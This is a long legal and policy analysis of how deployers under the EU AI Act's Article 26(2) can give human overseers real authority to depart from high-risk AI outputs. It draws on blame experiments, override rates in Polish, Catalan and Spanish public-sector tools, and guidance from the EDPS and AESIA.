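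Blame also depends on what people know about the AI's mistakes. When the researchers told participants how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third in the version where both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed. Bernstein said people who know the AI is imperfect also have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it.

### What managers and bystanders punish

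Overseers are more likely to be judged by a manager than by a jury. In a laboratory experiment, Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam gave people an AI recommendation that they could follow or ignore. Other participants, acting as managers, then set those people's bonuses. ResponseSource's *Workers are punished for ignoring AI advice*, a press release, reports that managers paid less to people who departed from the recommendation, even when departing from it was the better decision. Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations, even when correct* (January 2025) repeated the finding.

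In the model, a penalty for departures that turn out well is part of c, the fixed cost of any departure, so the overseer can't avoid it through good judgement. A finding of such a penalty would be the most direct evidence for the recruiter's problem. But the press release doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the pay cut, so the effect could be small despite the strong wording.

A field experiment found almost the reverse. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, the economist David Almog tested the idea behind his model, described above, in which workers fear a penalty for relying on AI. In July 2025 he hired 450 American freelancers to categorise images. They gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. An HR specialist then helped decide which 30% would be offered the same job again at double the pay. The specialist saw only accuracy for some workers,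 but for others also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

Workers switched in 30.5% of cases when their reliance on the AI was private and in 26.2% when it was visible. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They switched less often when their reliance was visible even though Almog had told them that specialists would judge them only on expected accuracy. Assuring the specialists of the workers' good track record made no difference.

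Their fear had some basis. When Almog later had returning workers rate one another, they treated three extra switches to the AI as slightly worse than one wrong answer, even though their pay depended only on their partner's accuracy.

The two experiments may be compatible. Almog's workers had already committed to an answer, so switching looked like a lack of confidence. In the bonus experiment the recommendation came first, so departing from it may have looked like defiance. If so, an overseer who records her own view before seeing the output is in a better position to depart from it than one who sees the output first. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, and the jobs also differed in other ways.

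The public does not reliably excuse people for following AI. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems*, a review, cites experiments in which people blamed judges who made a mistake after using AI advice in sentencing more than judges who had used none. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants divided responsibility between a decision-maker and an adviser on a scale where 50 meant equal shares. When someone followed selfish advice, participants assigned most of the responsibility to the decision-maker, giving the adviser a share of about 38 if it was a person and 36 if it was an AI.

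An overseer who follows the output to avoid blame may therefore be blamed anyway. But she acts on the blame she expects, and she may overestimate how much following the output would protect her.

### Answerable for what?

Overseers should still be accountable to someone. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone* describes an experiment in which managers reviewed documents and some learned that an "AI employee" had written theirs. Those managers caught fewer mistakes and were 44% more likely to pass the document on for further review instead of checking it themselves. The article attributes this to where they placed responsibility, rather than to greater trust in AI.

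In the classic experiment on accountability, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes missed problems and sometimes gave wrong instructions (*Accountability and Automation Bias*, 2000). Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions. Answering for other things, such as response time, did not have the same benefit. A recruiter judged only on how many CVs she reviews is accountable in this second way.

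The finding did not clearly hold for professionals. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues, telling airline pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation, though they may simply have been more careful people.

Holding Skitka's students accountable for their accuracy, which is a result, helped them. But their instruments showed the right answer to anyone who looked, and an error counted against them whether they had followed the aid or ignored it. Hiring is different because nobody can look up who will be a good employee. Suppose a recruiter departs from ten rankings, each of which is 80% likely to be wrong. All ten departures are sensible, because about two will turn out badly, whereas following the tool would have produced eight errors on average. If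 her manager judges each result separately, he will criticise her for those two, even though she should make the same decisions again. She could defend all ten if he instead judged her process by asking whether she read the CV, what she relied on and whether she considered the tool's reasons.

Psychologists have long favoured asking people how they reached a decision. In their review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think most carefully when they expect to explain their process to a well-informed listener whose opinion they do not know. When they know the listener's opinion, they tend to move towards it. A manager who praises the tool at every meeting therefore makes his questions about process less effective, because overseers already know his opinion.

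Some evidence also suggests that a better process reduces blame after a bad result. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up to the brain-bleed experiment with 282 participants. In both versions, the AI correctly flagged the scan, the radiologist disagreed, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when he had read it first without AI and then again with it. The work appeared in Nature Health in March, according to Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026).

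The extra reading removed most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI, although the radiologist was just as wrong. The experiment doesn't show how much of this benefit came from looking twice and how much from forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. Looking twice also takes longer, so a hospital that requires it without reducing the number of scans would replace fear of blame with time pressure.

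Process accountability can also go wrong if "good process" comes to mean agreeing with the tool, because following the tool would then again be the recruiter's safest choice.

### From American jurors to European employees

The mock jurors read a page or two of text, heard no opposing experts and did not deliberate. They judged a case in which someone had already suffered harm and sued. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is very confident that an output is wrong should still reject it, because avoiding the harm also avoids the lawsuit. None of the juror experiments measured whether fear of liability makes doctors follow AI more often.

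US malpractice law is even less informative about a recruiter in Germany. The AI Act's fines fall on the deployer, and the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, so an overseer's personal liability depends mainly on national law. A German applicant who suffers discrimination normally claims compensation from the employer. If the employer then tries to recover the money from the recruiter, the labour courts limit what she owes. She owes nothing for slight negligence, a share for ordinary negligence, and usually the full amount only for gross negligence or intent. For a public official, such as one who reviews benefit decisions, the state is liable in the first place and can recover the money from her only if she acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

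German doctors are closer to the people in the experiments, because a patient can sue the treating doctor as well as the hospital. For most other overseers, the risk is a poor appraisal, a formal warning or a lost promotion. The bonus experiment and Almog's study are therefore more relevant to them than the juror studies, even though they used invented managers and short online jobs. Legal protection from reprisals would reduce some of these risks, but overseers could still lose their manager's good opinion.

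Jurors also hear about both kinds of mistake, but an employer seldom learns that a rejection was wrong. The gap between D and F could therefore be wider for a recruiter than for a radiologist, even if the recruiter's manager is as fair as a juror.

Article 26(2) cannot change how jurors or voters assign blame, and a hospital does not breach it merely because its doctors fear being sued. But a deployer controls how its own managers respond to mistakes. If the supermarket warns a recruiter for a bad hire she made against the ranking, but not for an equally bad hire the tool had ranked first, the supermarket itself has created the difference in blame. Managers may do this without any written rule, as they reportedly did in the bonus experiment, so an appraisal form that doesn't mention departures is only weak evidence that the supermarket treats both mistakes alike.

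## How often do overseers depart from outputs, and are they right when they do?

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups. Counsellors could change the result but, according to the labour ministry, did so in only 0.58% of cases. Catalan prison staff and Spanish police officers have followed their risk tools about 95% of the time. All three tools serve purposes that Annex III lists as sensitive. They mostly add up weighted answers, so a court might not count all of them as AI, but their users had much the same job as an overseer under Article 26(2).

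### Poland's job centres

The Polish algorithm scored the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from existing records, such as age and education, and a counsellor filled in the rest after an interview. About a third of unemployed people ended up in the third group, which shut them out of most training and job schemes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that they could not appeal.

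The 0.58% comes from a letter the ministry sent to job centre directors in 2015, so it covers only the tool's early period. According to the same letter, 49.3% of counsellors had changed a result at least once. The two figures are consistent, since the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people in 2014, and 0.58% of 234 is between one and two. About half the counsellors had therefore changed results, but very rarely.

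To change a result, a counsellor had to type a justification. The software also displayed a warning that it registered every change, and the ministry could check them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska write that staff were reluctant to make changes partly because of the time this took and the possibility of a check. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above. A counsellor whose manager has banned changes lacks authority even on the formal reading.

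Counsellors also knew little about the people they were classifying. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, and in 2015 most took four minutes or less. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same algorithm, concludes that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shaped how staff oversaw it, and that a tendency to over-rely on computers did not fully explain their behaviour.

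The tool was probably not accurate, so accuracy is unlikely to explain why so few of its outputs were changed. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the tool's data were unreliable and that its designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of their analysis. A tool with these flaws is very unlikely to have sorted more than 99% of people correctly.

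The override rate also misses some of the counsellors' influence. The list of obstacles to finding work had no entry for homelessness, so a counsellor might tick "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. This choice affected the score before there was any result to override.

### Catalonia's prisons

RisCanvi, which Catalonia's prisons have used since 2009, estimates how likely inmates are to reoffend, harm themselves, attack others in prison or break the terms of temporary leave. Staff interview inmates every six months and enter their findings, and about 100 "validators" decide whether the resulting risk level is right. Jordi Camps, a justice department official, said that the validators agree with the algorithm "in 95% of cases, if not more", according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*.

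That figure is an official's estimate, given to a journalist around 2021, not a published count. It concerns the risk level, not the decision about the inmate. Camps stressed that a rating does not determine whether someone stays in prison or is released. A prison team could therefore accept every rating and still make decisions that seem to go against them.

RisCanvi may be about as accurate as its users. Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist who has studied it, describes it on the website of the Catalan research institution ICREA as comparable in accuracy to human experts and usually more lenient. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with a machine-learning version of RisCanvi and focus groups with professionals. The professionals did not want a fully automated system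 but valued the algorithm for double-checking difficult cases.

Matching the experts is a modest standard here. In official figures from 2014, RisCanvi had rated 77% of reoffenders as medium or high risk, but more than four in five people with such a rating did not reoffend. A 2024 audit by the data firm Dribia found that even the full version of the assessment missed about 72% of violent reoffenders (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026, *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*). A validator who agrees with a rating that turns out to be wrong has not necessarily overlooked anything, because the file may contain no sign of what the inmate will do.

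Martínez Cristóbal suggests that judges fear being solely responsible for a mistake if they go against the tool. This is plausible, given how jurors and voters assign blame, but he relies on legal scholarship and official documents and has no data on how often staff suppressed doubts. The Catalan government planned to update the algorithm in 2025, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025), so the 95% figure describes an earlier version.

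### Spain's police

In most of Spain, when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a form and the VioGén system assigns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". The level determines how much police protection she gets. Officers keep the system's level in 95% of cases, according to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). Eticas carried out the audit without access to the system's data.

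Eticas took that figure from a 2014 study, as did AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020), and Martínez Cristóbal took it from Eticas. The figure is still cited in 2026, but it rests on one measurement made before several revisions of the system.

Officers may raise the risk level but not lower it. The 95% therefore includes an unknown number of cases in which the officer thought the level was too high.

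The one-way rule also makes fear of blame a poor explanation for leaving scores unchanged. An officer who raises a low score unnecessarily takes up some police time, but if he leaves it alone and the woman is killed, the consequences for him could be much worse. In the threshold model, F is far larger than D, so he should raise the score even if he has only a slight doubt. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that police in Madrid accepted a "low" score for Lobna Hemid in 2022 and sent her home without further protection. Her husband stabbed her to death seven weeks later.

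Workload may explain more of the officers' reliance on the score. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied on it more heavily when the pandemic increased their workload. According to Martínez Cristóbal, officers who disagree with the score must also write an additional report. Raising a case from low to medium risk creates further work, because the police must then reassess it every 30 days instead of every 60.

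The tool has some predictive value. A 2017 study by its developers put its "area under the curve" between 0.658 and 0.8. This is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a case with renewed violence than to one without, so 0.5 would be no better than chance. Killings are much harder to predict. Of 15 women killed in 2014 who had previously reported their attacker, 14 had a low or unspecified risk level, AlgorithmWatch reports. About 94% of all active cases were in the two lowest categories in 2015, so the score apparently did little to single out the women who were killed. However, 15 is a small number, and police protection may have saved other women rated high-risk.

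### Why a low override rate proves little

Suppose three supermarkets each review 1,000 rankings, and the recruiters in each depart from 50.

- At the first, 50 rankings were wrong and the recruiters corrected them all.
- At the second, 250 were wrong, but the recruiters trusted the tool and noticed only 50.
- At the third, 250 were also wrong. The recruiters noticed 200, but corrected only the 50 worst because their manager counts departures.

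Three supermarkets could have the same override rate of 5% for different reasons. The first has an accurate tool, the second has recruiters with automation bias, and the third discourages its recruiters from departing from the tool's outputs. *SCHUFA* showed that the reason may not matter much under Article 22 of the GDPR, but it matters a great deal under Article 26(2) of the AI Act, which requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training and authority. Only the third supermarket has undermined its recruiters' authority, while the second probably has a problem with competence or training.

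Three further kinds of evidence can help to tell them apart. A supermarket can add invented CVs with rankings it knows are wrong, and count how many the recruiters correct. It can ask recruiters confidentially for their own views and compare these with what they did. And it can remove one of the obstacles to departing, such as an approval rule, and see what changes.

| Test | Accurate tool | Automation bias | Costly departures |
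|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Recruiters correct most of them | They follow most of them and see nothing wrong | They follow many that they doubt |
| Confidential views | Few doubts | Few doubts | Many more doubts than departures |
| Removing a cost | Little change | Little change | More departures |

None of these tests is conclusive. An unchanged departure rate does not prove that the recruiter is free to depart, because some other consequence may still deter her. And if penalties have led her to stop reading CVs, she will miss the planted errors and have no doubts to report. The supermarket would have to remove the penalties and wait to see whether she starts reading again.

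No one appears to have published such tests for the Polish, Catalan or Spanish tools. The Polish evidence most clearly suggests that counsellors kept results because the written reasons, the on-screen warning and the local bans made changing them harder. The five-minute interviews suggest that many counsellors also knew too little to object. The causes in Catalonia and Spain remain unclear.

### Managers and judges who overruled the algorithm

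If overseers are usually wrong when they depart from AI outputs, making departures easier will do harm. The best-known evidence from hiring supports that worry. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. Workers hired after the companies introduced the test stayed in their jobs about 15% longer.

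Hoffman and her colleagues mainly asked what happened when managers used their discretion. They counted an exception when, for example, a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner. If the managers had made exceptions because they noticed something the test missed, those workers should have stayed at least as long, so many of the exceptions seem to have been mistakes or favouritism.

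How long someone stays is only one measure of a good hire, and the test was far simpler than current hiring software. But these managers were in much the same position as the recruiter, and more freedom to overrule the test would probably have made their results worse.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, reports that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations, and most of those overrides were no better than random. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Bail decisions are difficult to evaluate because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the study used the near-random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom release many more people than others.

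The better judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events. A penalty on every override would deter all judges, including the better ones, and removing it would give all of them more freedom to override. An employer in this position would gain more from finding out who overrides well, and why, than from changing how often everyone overrides.

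*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Eli Ben-Michael, D. James Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with results more favourable to judges. Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, were shown a risk assessment before deciding on bail in a randomly chosen set of cases. Seeing the assessment did not make their decisions more accurate, but replacing the judge with the assessment, or with a large language model, would have made them less accurate. The assessment uses only nine facts about a defendant, and the language model was much weaker than those available now, so the result is weak evidence of how a judge would compare with a current system.

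### When the score is wrong

Average results can hide whether people resist mistaken outputs, which is what matters most for oversight. A software fault in Allegheny County made it possible to test this, because for a time the child welfare tool showed call workers some miscalculated scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out the correct scores and compared how the workers had reacted.

The workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even if departing from it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had taken the report themselves and could look at the family's records, so they could often tell that the score did not fit the case.

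This resembles the planted-error test, but with real cases, and it counts against the idea that people always defer to a computer. It is still consistent with the pressure that Allegheny's staff described to Kawakami and colleagues, because workers may correct scores that are plainly wrong and still go along with doubtful ones, as the recruiter does in the threshold model. The workers' departures also had a better basis than many hiring managers' exceptions, because a person can check for an error in the data but cannot look up in a CV how long an applicant will stay.

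### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

Discrimination is another kind of error, and it is harder to see in a single file. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025) tested whether human oversight prevents it. In this study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to be fair, others received them from a generic AI that discriminated, and a third group received none.

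The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not remove the bias. With the fair AI, their choices were less biased by gender but still affected by their own prejudices. A deployer wanting fairer decisions would therefore have gained more by choosing the fair system than by relying on staff to correct the discriminatory one.

In the researchers' subsequent interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether the company had stated those interests or the participants had assumed them. They also wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation. The EDPS takes this as a sign that employees are reluctant to defy their organisation's goals, even discriminatory ones.

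An overseer may follow a discriminatory output without being afraid to depart from it. A recruiter who thinks her job is to find whoever will suit the company best may follow a discriminatory ranking without thinking she is doing anything wrong. Removing a penalty for departing from the ranking will not change her mind, because she was not trying to depart from it. She needs training and support more than authority. If Laux and Ruschemeier are right that overseers should apply non-discrimination law, her employer has to tell her so and make clear that it wants her to reject such a ranking even when the top-ranked candidate looks profitable.

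The experiment does not show how often the professionals would have departed from the outputs at work, where a manager might criticise them for it. People without a career at stake can be just as compliant. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between job applicants with the help of a simulated AI. With no recommendations or neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white applicants at similar rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one group, participants chose that group up to about 90% of the time. No employer was putting pressure on them, so formal authority and the absence of penalties were not enough to keep their choices independent of the AI.

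### What changes as systems improve

A more accurate system leaves an overseer fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to override by mistake. Suppose a recruiter corrects 80% of a tool's wrong rankings but also overrides 5% of its correct ones. If 100 of 1,000 rankings are wrong, she corrects 80 and adds 45 new errors, reducing the total from 100 to 65. If a better tool gets only 20 wrong, she corrects 16 and adds 49, raising the total from 20 to 53. She adds more errors than she removes once the tool's error rate falls below about 6%.

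The figures are invented, but experiments show a similar pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

A recruiter who knows that the tool has improved should need stronger evidence before she rejects a ranking, because p in the threshold formula starts lower. Her 5% should then fall. But she will adjust only if somebody tells her how accurate the tool is on applicants like the ones she sees. An improved tool may also make errors that are harder to spot, in which case her 80% falls as well.

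The override rate at a well-run deployer should therefore decline as its system improves, and an authority would be mistaken to treat that decline as evidence of pressure on overseers. The recruiter's freedom to depart still matters for the rankings that remain wrong. If her employer has replaced its tool twice but still punishes departures, she will hesitate over the 20 wrong rankings just as she did over the 100, and the improved average does not help those 20 applicants.

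### Does oversight excuse bad systems?

Ben Green (2022) thinks the problem is relying on overseers at all. He examined 41 policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* and found two connected flaws. People are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. As a result, the policies legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms, because an agency can point to the overseer and leave the algorithm as it is. Agencies and vendors can also shift responsibility to the overseer when something goes wrong.

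Poland fits this account well. The tool was badly designed, but the ministry could say that counsellors made the final decision. They changed one result in 170. The government withdrew the profiling because the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the way it had been introduced violated data protection standards, not because of the counsellors' oversight.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The AI Act takes a small step in this direction by requiring public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. It does not require them to put the system to a public vote or prove by experiment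 that their overseers catch errors.

If Green is right, the substantive reading of Article 26(2) solves only part of the problem. A supermarket could abolish every penalty for departing from its hiring tool's rankings, present its satisfied recruiters as proof that the tool is safe, and still reject hundreds of good applicants because the recruiters cannot tell which rankings are wrong. Defenders of the substantive reading should not promise that free overseers will make a bad system acceptable. The Act does not rely on overseers to do this, since it also requires providers to meet standards on accuracy, data and risk management.

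His argument counts more strongly against the formal reading, though. Under that reading, a deployer gains the legitimacy of human oversight by adding one line to a job description and can still penalise anyone who acts on it, so the recruiter serves mainly as someone to blame.

### Does freedom bring back human bias?

The Polish government introduced profiling partly because it thought counsellors' decisions were arbitrary and varied too much from place to place. Its concern about discretion had some basis. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report that some counsellors made sure homeless people ended up in the third group, which received almost no help, whatever the algorithm's score. The official manual allowed staff to change a result if a person's attitude didn't seem to match their answers, which makes it easy for staff to act on a dislike.

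Eticas has a similar concern about VioGén, even though it criticises the police for changing so few scores. According to a text archived by the AI Incident Database, officers without clear instructions on when to intervene can reintroduce bias, and women may get different scores depending on who files the case. Levitina argues that organisations need to assess human control continuously, because it can otherwise make outcomes worse.

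The limited version of the substantive reading leaves room to deal with this, since it protects the act of departing from an output, not poor judgement in doing so. Hoffman and her colleagues' results would justify a supermarket in telling a manager that the last ten people she hired as exceptions left within a month, but not in deducting money for each exception before anyone knows how the hire turned out.

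If most people override badly, an employer could sensibly discourage all overrides of a system outside the high-risk rules. For a high-risk system, however, lawmakers have decided that someone must be able to depart from its outputs, and Article 26(2) requires that person to have both competence and authority. If an overseer's judgement is poor, the deployer has to train or replace her, because making her afraid to override would take away her authority without making her more competent.

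The Spanish police also limit discretion by allowing departures in one direction only. An officer can give a woman more protection than the algorithm suggests but never less, so an officer's prejudice or carelessness cannot take away protection that the score would have given her. However, officers cannot correct a score that is too high, even when it diverts police from someone in greater danger. Article 14(4)(d) gives overseers the power to depart from outputs "in any particular situation", so a one-way rule would be compatible with it only under the qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate". The rule has a fair chance of meeting that test where mistakenly reducing protection could lead to a death. In hiring, a rule that recruiters may only move applicants up would protect nobody in particular, because every applicant who moves up takes an interview from someone else.

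## What must a deployer do, and how could an authority check it?

The AI Act's binding rules on how a deployer runs human oversight are short. Non-binding guidance provides the details, such as how many cases an overseer should handle in a shift or what may happen to her after she stops the system.

### What the Act requires

Article 26(1) requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions for use. Suppose a benefits office buys a tool that recommends suspending some payments. If the instructions state that a caseworker must be able to continue payments that the tool recommends suspending, the office must organise its work so that she can. The office also has duties under Article 26(2).

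Article 26 does not expressly require the office to write down what its overseers may do. But paragraph 12, on the European Commission's page for the article, obliges deployers to cooperate with authorities in any action they take concerning the system, and an office without records will struggle to show that it complied. Sharma, in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, describes teams that point to an organisation chart as proof of oversight. He would rather see a named reviewer, what she may decide, what should make her intervene, whom she can turn to, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. This is a consultant's advice based on about a dozen clients, not a list of legal requirements, but an inspector would probably ask for much the same.

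Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. Sharma explains that this applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain systems for credit scoring and for life and health insurance. The benefits office must therefore do an assessment, while a supermarket with a hiring tool normally does not have to. According to *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, the assessment must describe how the deployer will implement human oversight and the deployer's internal governance and complaint arrangements.

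The office only has to describe its oversight, not prove that it works. It could write "a caseworker reviews every recommendation and may override it" and omit that she loses appraisal marks for overriding. That sentence is still useful, because an inspector can later compare it with the appraisal form. The 2024 text of Article 27 also requires the deployer to send the results to the market surveillance authority and to update the assessment when it becomes outdated. The Digital Omnibus has since amended the article, so details of the procedure may differ.

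Authorities have fairly strong powers to check whether deployers comply. Article 74 extends the EU's general market surveillance regulation to everyone the Act covers, including deployers, so authorities can demand documents and data and inspect premises unannounced. Lawmakers wrote that regulation with physical products in mind, and its list of powers does not mention private interviews with staff. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think a deployer has broken the Act, including a claimant or a caseworker, can complain to the authority.

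Article 99 sets the maximum fine for breaching Article 26 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000. Authorities setting the amount must consider, among other things, whether the breach was intentional and how far the deployer cooperated. An email from a manager ordering staff to agree with the tool would count against the deployer. Giving an authority misleading information can lead to a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

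Article 99 does not list Article 27 among the provisions with the €15 million ceiling, so the penalty for skipping the assessment depends on national law. Member states also decide whether, and how far, fines apply to public authorities. In some countries, the benefits office may face no fine for conduct that could cost a bank millions, although the supervising authority could still order the office to change its practice.

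The chapter on penalties has applied since August 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But Articles 26 and 27 do not bind deployers of Annex III systems until December 2027, so no authority can yet fine anyone for breaching them.

### What the EDPS recommends

The most detailed guidance is the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026. The EDPS wrote it for EU institutions to assess their own oversight and says it is not a formal compliance test. A national benefits office can borrow from it, but the results would not prove that the office had complied with Article 26(2) or breached it.

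Two items on the checklist concern authority. The operator's task description should explicitly state that she can override the system's decisions. Operators should also have a formal way to pause or halt the whole system when they suspect a systemic fault, "without risk of reprisal or adverse consequences". The checklist doesn't extend this protection to a caseworker who overrides a single decision, which she will do far more often. A deployer that wants to protect her therefore needs to apply the broader principle in the EDPS's 2025 TechDispatch that operators must not fear consequences for overriding.

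The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) also recommends setting a maximum workload for each shift, giving overseers no other tasks during oversight, and letting them rest after high-stakes or distressing decisions. Override buttons should be easy to reach. The organisation should record and analyse every override, and check a sample of its decision logs, for example 10%, that includes both positive and negative outcomes. After a failure, it should look for the underlying cause rather than someone to blame.

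The checklist recommends a formal escalation route, ending with senior management if necessary, for disagreements between overseers or between an overseer and a system that reports high confidence. This is sensible when two caseworkers disagree. But when a caseworker disagrees with the tool, escalation can leave her needing her boss's approval to depart from its output, even though the tool can be wrong when it reports high confidence. The office could avoid this by letting her decision stand until someone who has read the file replaces it.

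The second half of the TechDispatch, on which the checklist builds, starts with ordinary working conditions: stable contracts, fair wages and healthy hours. Stable contracts matter for authority because a caseworker on a three-month contract may wonder whether overriding the tool will affect her renewal, even if nobody has threatened her.

The EDPS also wants training to include real examples of system failures and criteria for cases with no single right answer. It suggests that overseers could record their own view before seeing the output. For critical decisions, it recommends a second person, who can either assess the case independently at the same time or review the first person's decision afterwards. If an office requires the later review only when an overseer overrides the system, it has created an approval rule for overrides.

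The EDPS also draws on the legal scholar Johann Laux's six principles of "institutionalised distrust". They include publishing the results of tests of human oversight and limiting how long supervisors serve, so that they do not become too close to the institution. The checklist recommends rotating operators between tasks to keep them alert. Rotation could hide a reprisal if the office moves only the caseworkers who override the AI most often, but fixing the rota in advance would prevent that.

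### The Spanish guide and the draft standard

Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), published a non-binding guide to human oversight in December 2025, which it plans to update for the Digital Omnibus. One of the guide's two running examples is a system that proposes how much aid to give families at risk of social exclusion. AESIA recommends that a public official validate each proposal before it takes effect. It advises against letting the system act first and correcting it later, because the harm to people's rights may be hard to undo. The log should record both the action the system proposed and the one the official finally took.

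The guide also describes a "forced error" mode, in which the system produces wrong outputs to test whether staff notice. In the aid example, the system suggests an amount that does not fit the family's income and needs, and the official has to notice the error and enter the right range. The guide does not cover what happens to an official who rejects many proposals. It does not mention targets, appraisals or reprisals, so a deployer could follow it completely and still penalise officials every time they depart from an output.

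AESIA refers readers to prEN 18229-1, a draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. That reference is out of date because the standards bodies have since divided up the material. Part 1 now covers only logging, according to the May 2026 draft in CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and human oversight has moved to Part 3, prEN 18229-3. Germany's standards institute published that part on 7 August 2026 for comment until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). CEN and CENELEC (2025) aimed to finish it by the end of 2026 but do not appear to have done so yet.

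The draft's table of contents, which DIN has published, lists separate requirements for functions to disregard, override and reverse an output, three verbs that the Act doesn't define. Other headings cover overload and conflict, testing for automation bias, and oversight measures that the provider leaves to the deployer. Only one heading, in the part on remote biometric identification, mentions reviewers' independence. DIN describes the document as primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so the benefits office would mainly notice its effect through better instructions for use. An international guidance document on human oversight, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), was also still a draft when its comment period ended in February 2026.

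Other compliance tools also focus on providers. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns Articles 9 to 15 into a list of questions for providers of hiring systems, developed with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The paper describes technical compliance as only a first level, because full compliance also depends on organisational procedures and governance suited to the sector.

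### Two benefits offices

Two hypothetical benefits offices show how the legal duties and the guidance could apply. Both use the same tool, which gives every housing benefit claim a risk score and recommends suspending payment when the score is high. A caseworker reviews each recommendation and can continue the payment. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits, so the tool is likely to be high-risk.

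| | Weak arrangement | Stronger arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Job description | She "may override the recommendation" | She may disregard, override or reverse any recommendation, or decide without the score |
| Approval | A team leader must approve each continued payment, and the suspension starts at midnight if she has not answered | No approval to continue a payment; a second caseworker reads the file before any suspension, and payment continues meanwhile |
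| Targets | 60 claims a day and at least 90% agreement with the tool | At most 30 claims a day and no agreement target |
| Reasons | 150 words to continue a payment, none to suspend it | Two lines for either decision |
| Reprisals | A warning if a continued payment turns out to be wrong, nothing if a suspension does | The same review for both mistakes, and a written rule that nobody loses marks for departing as such |

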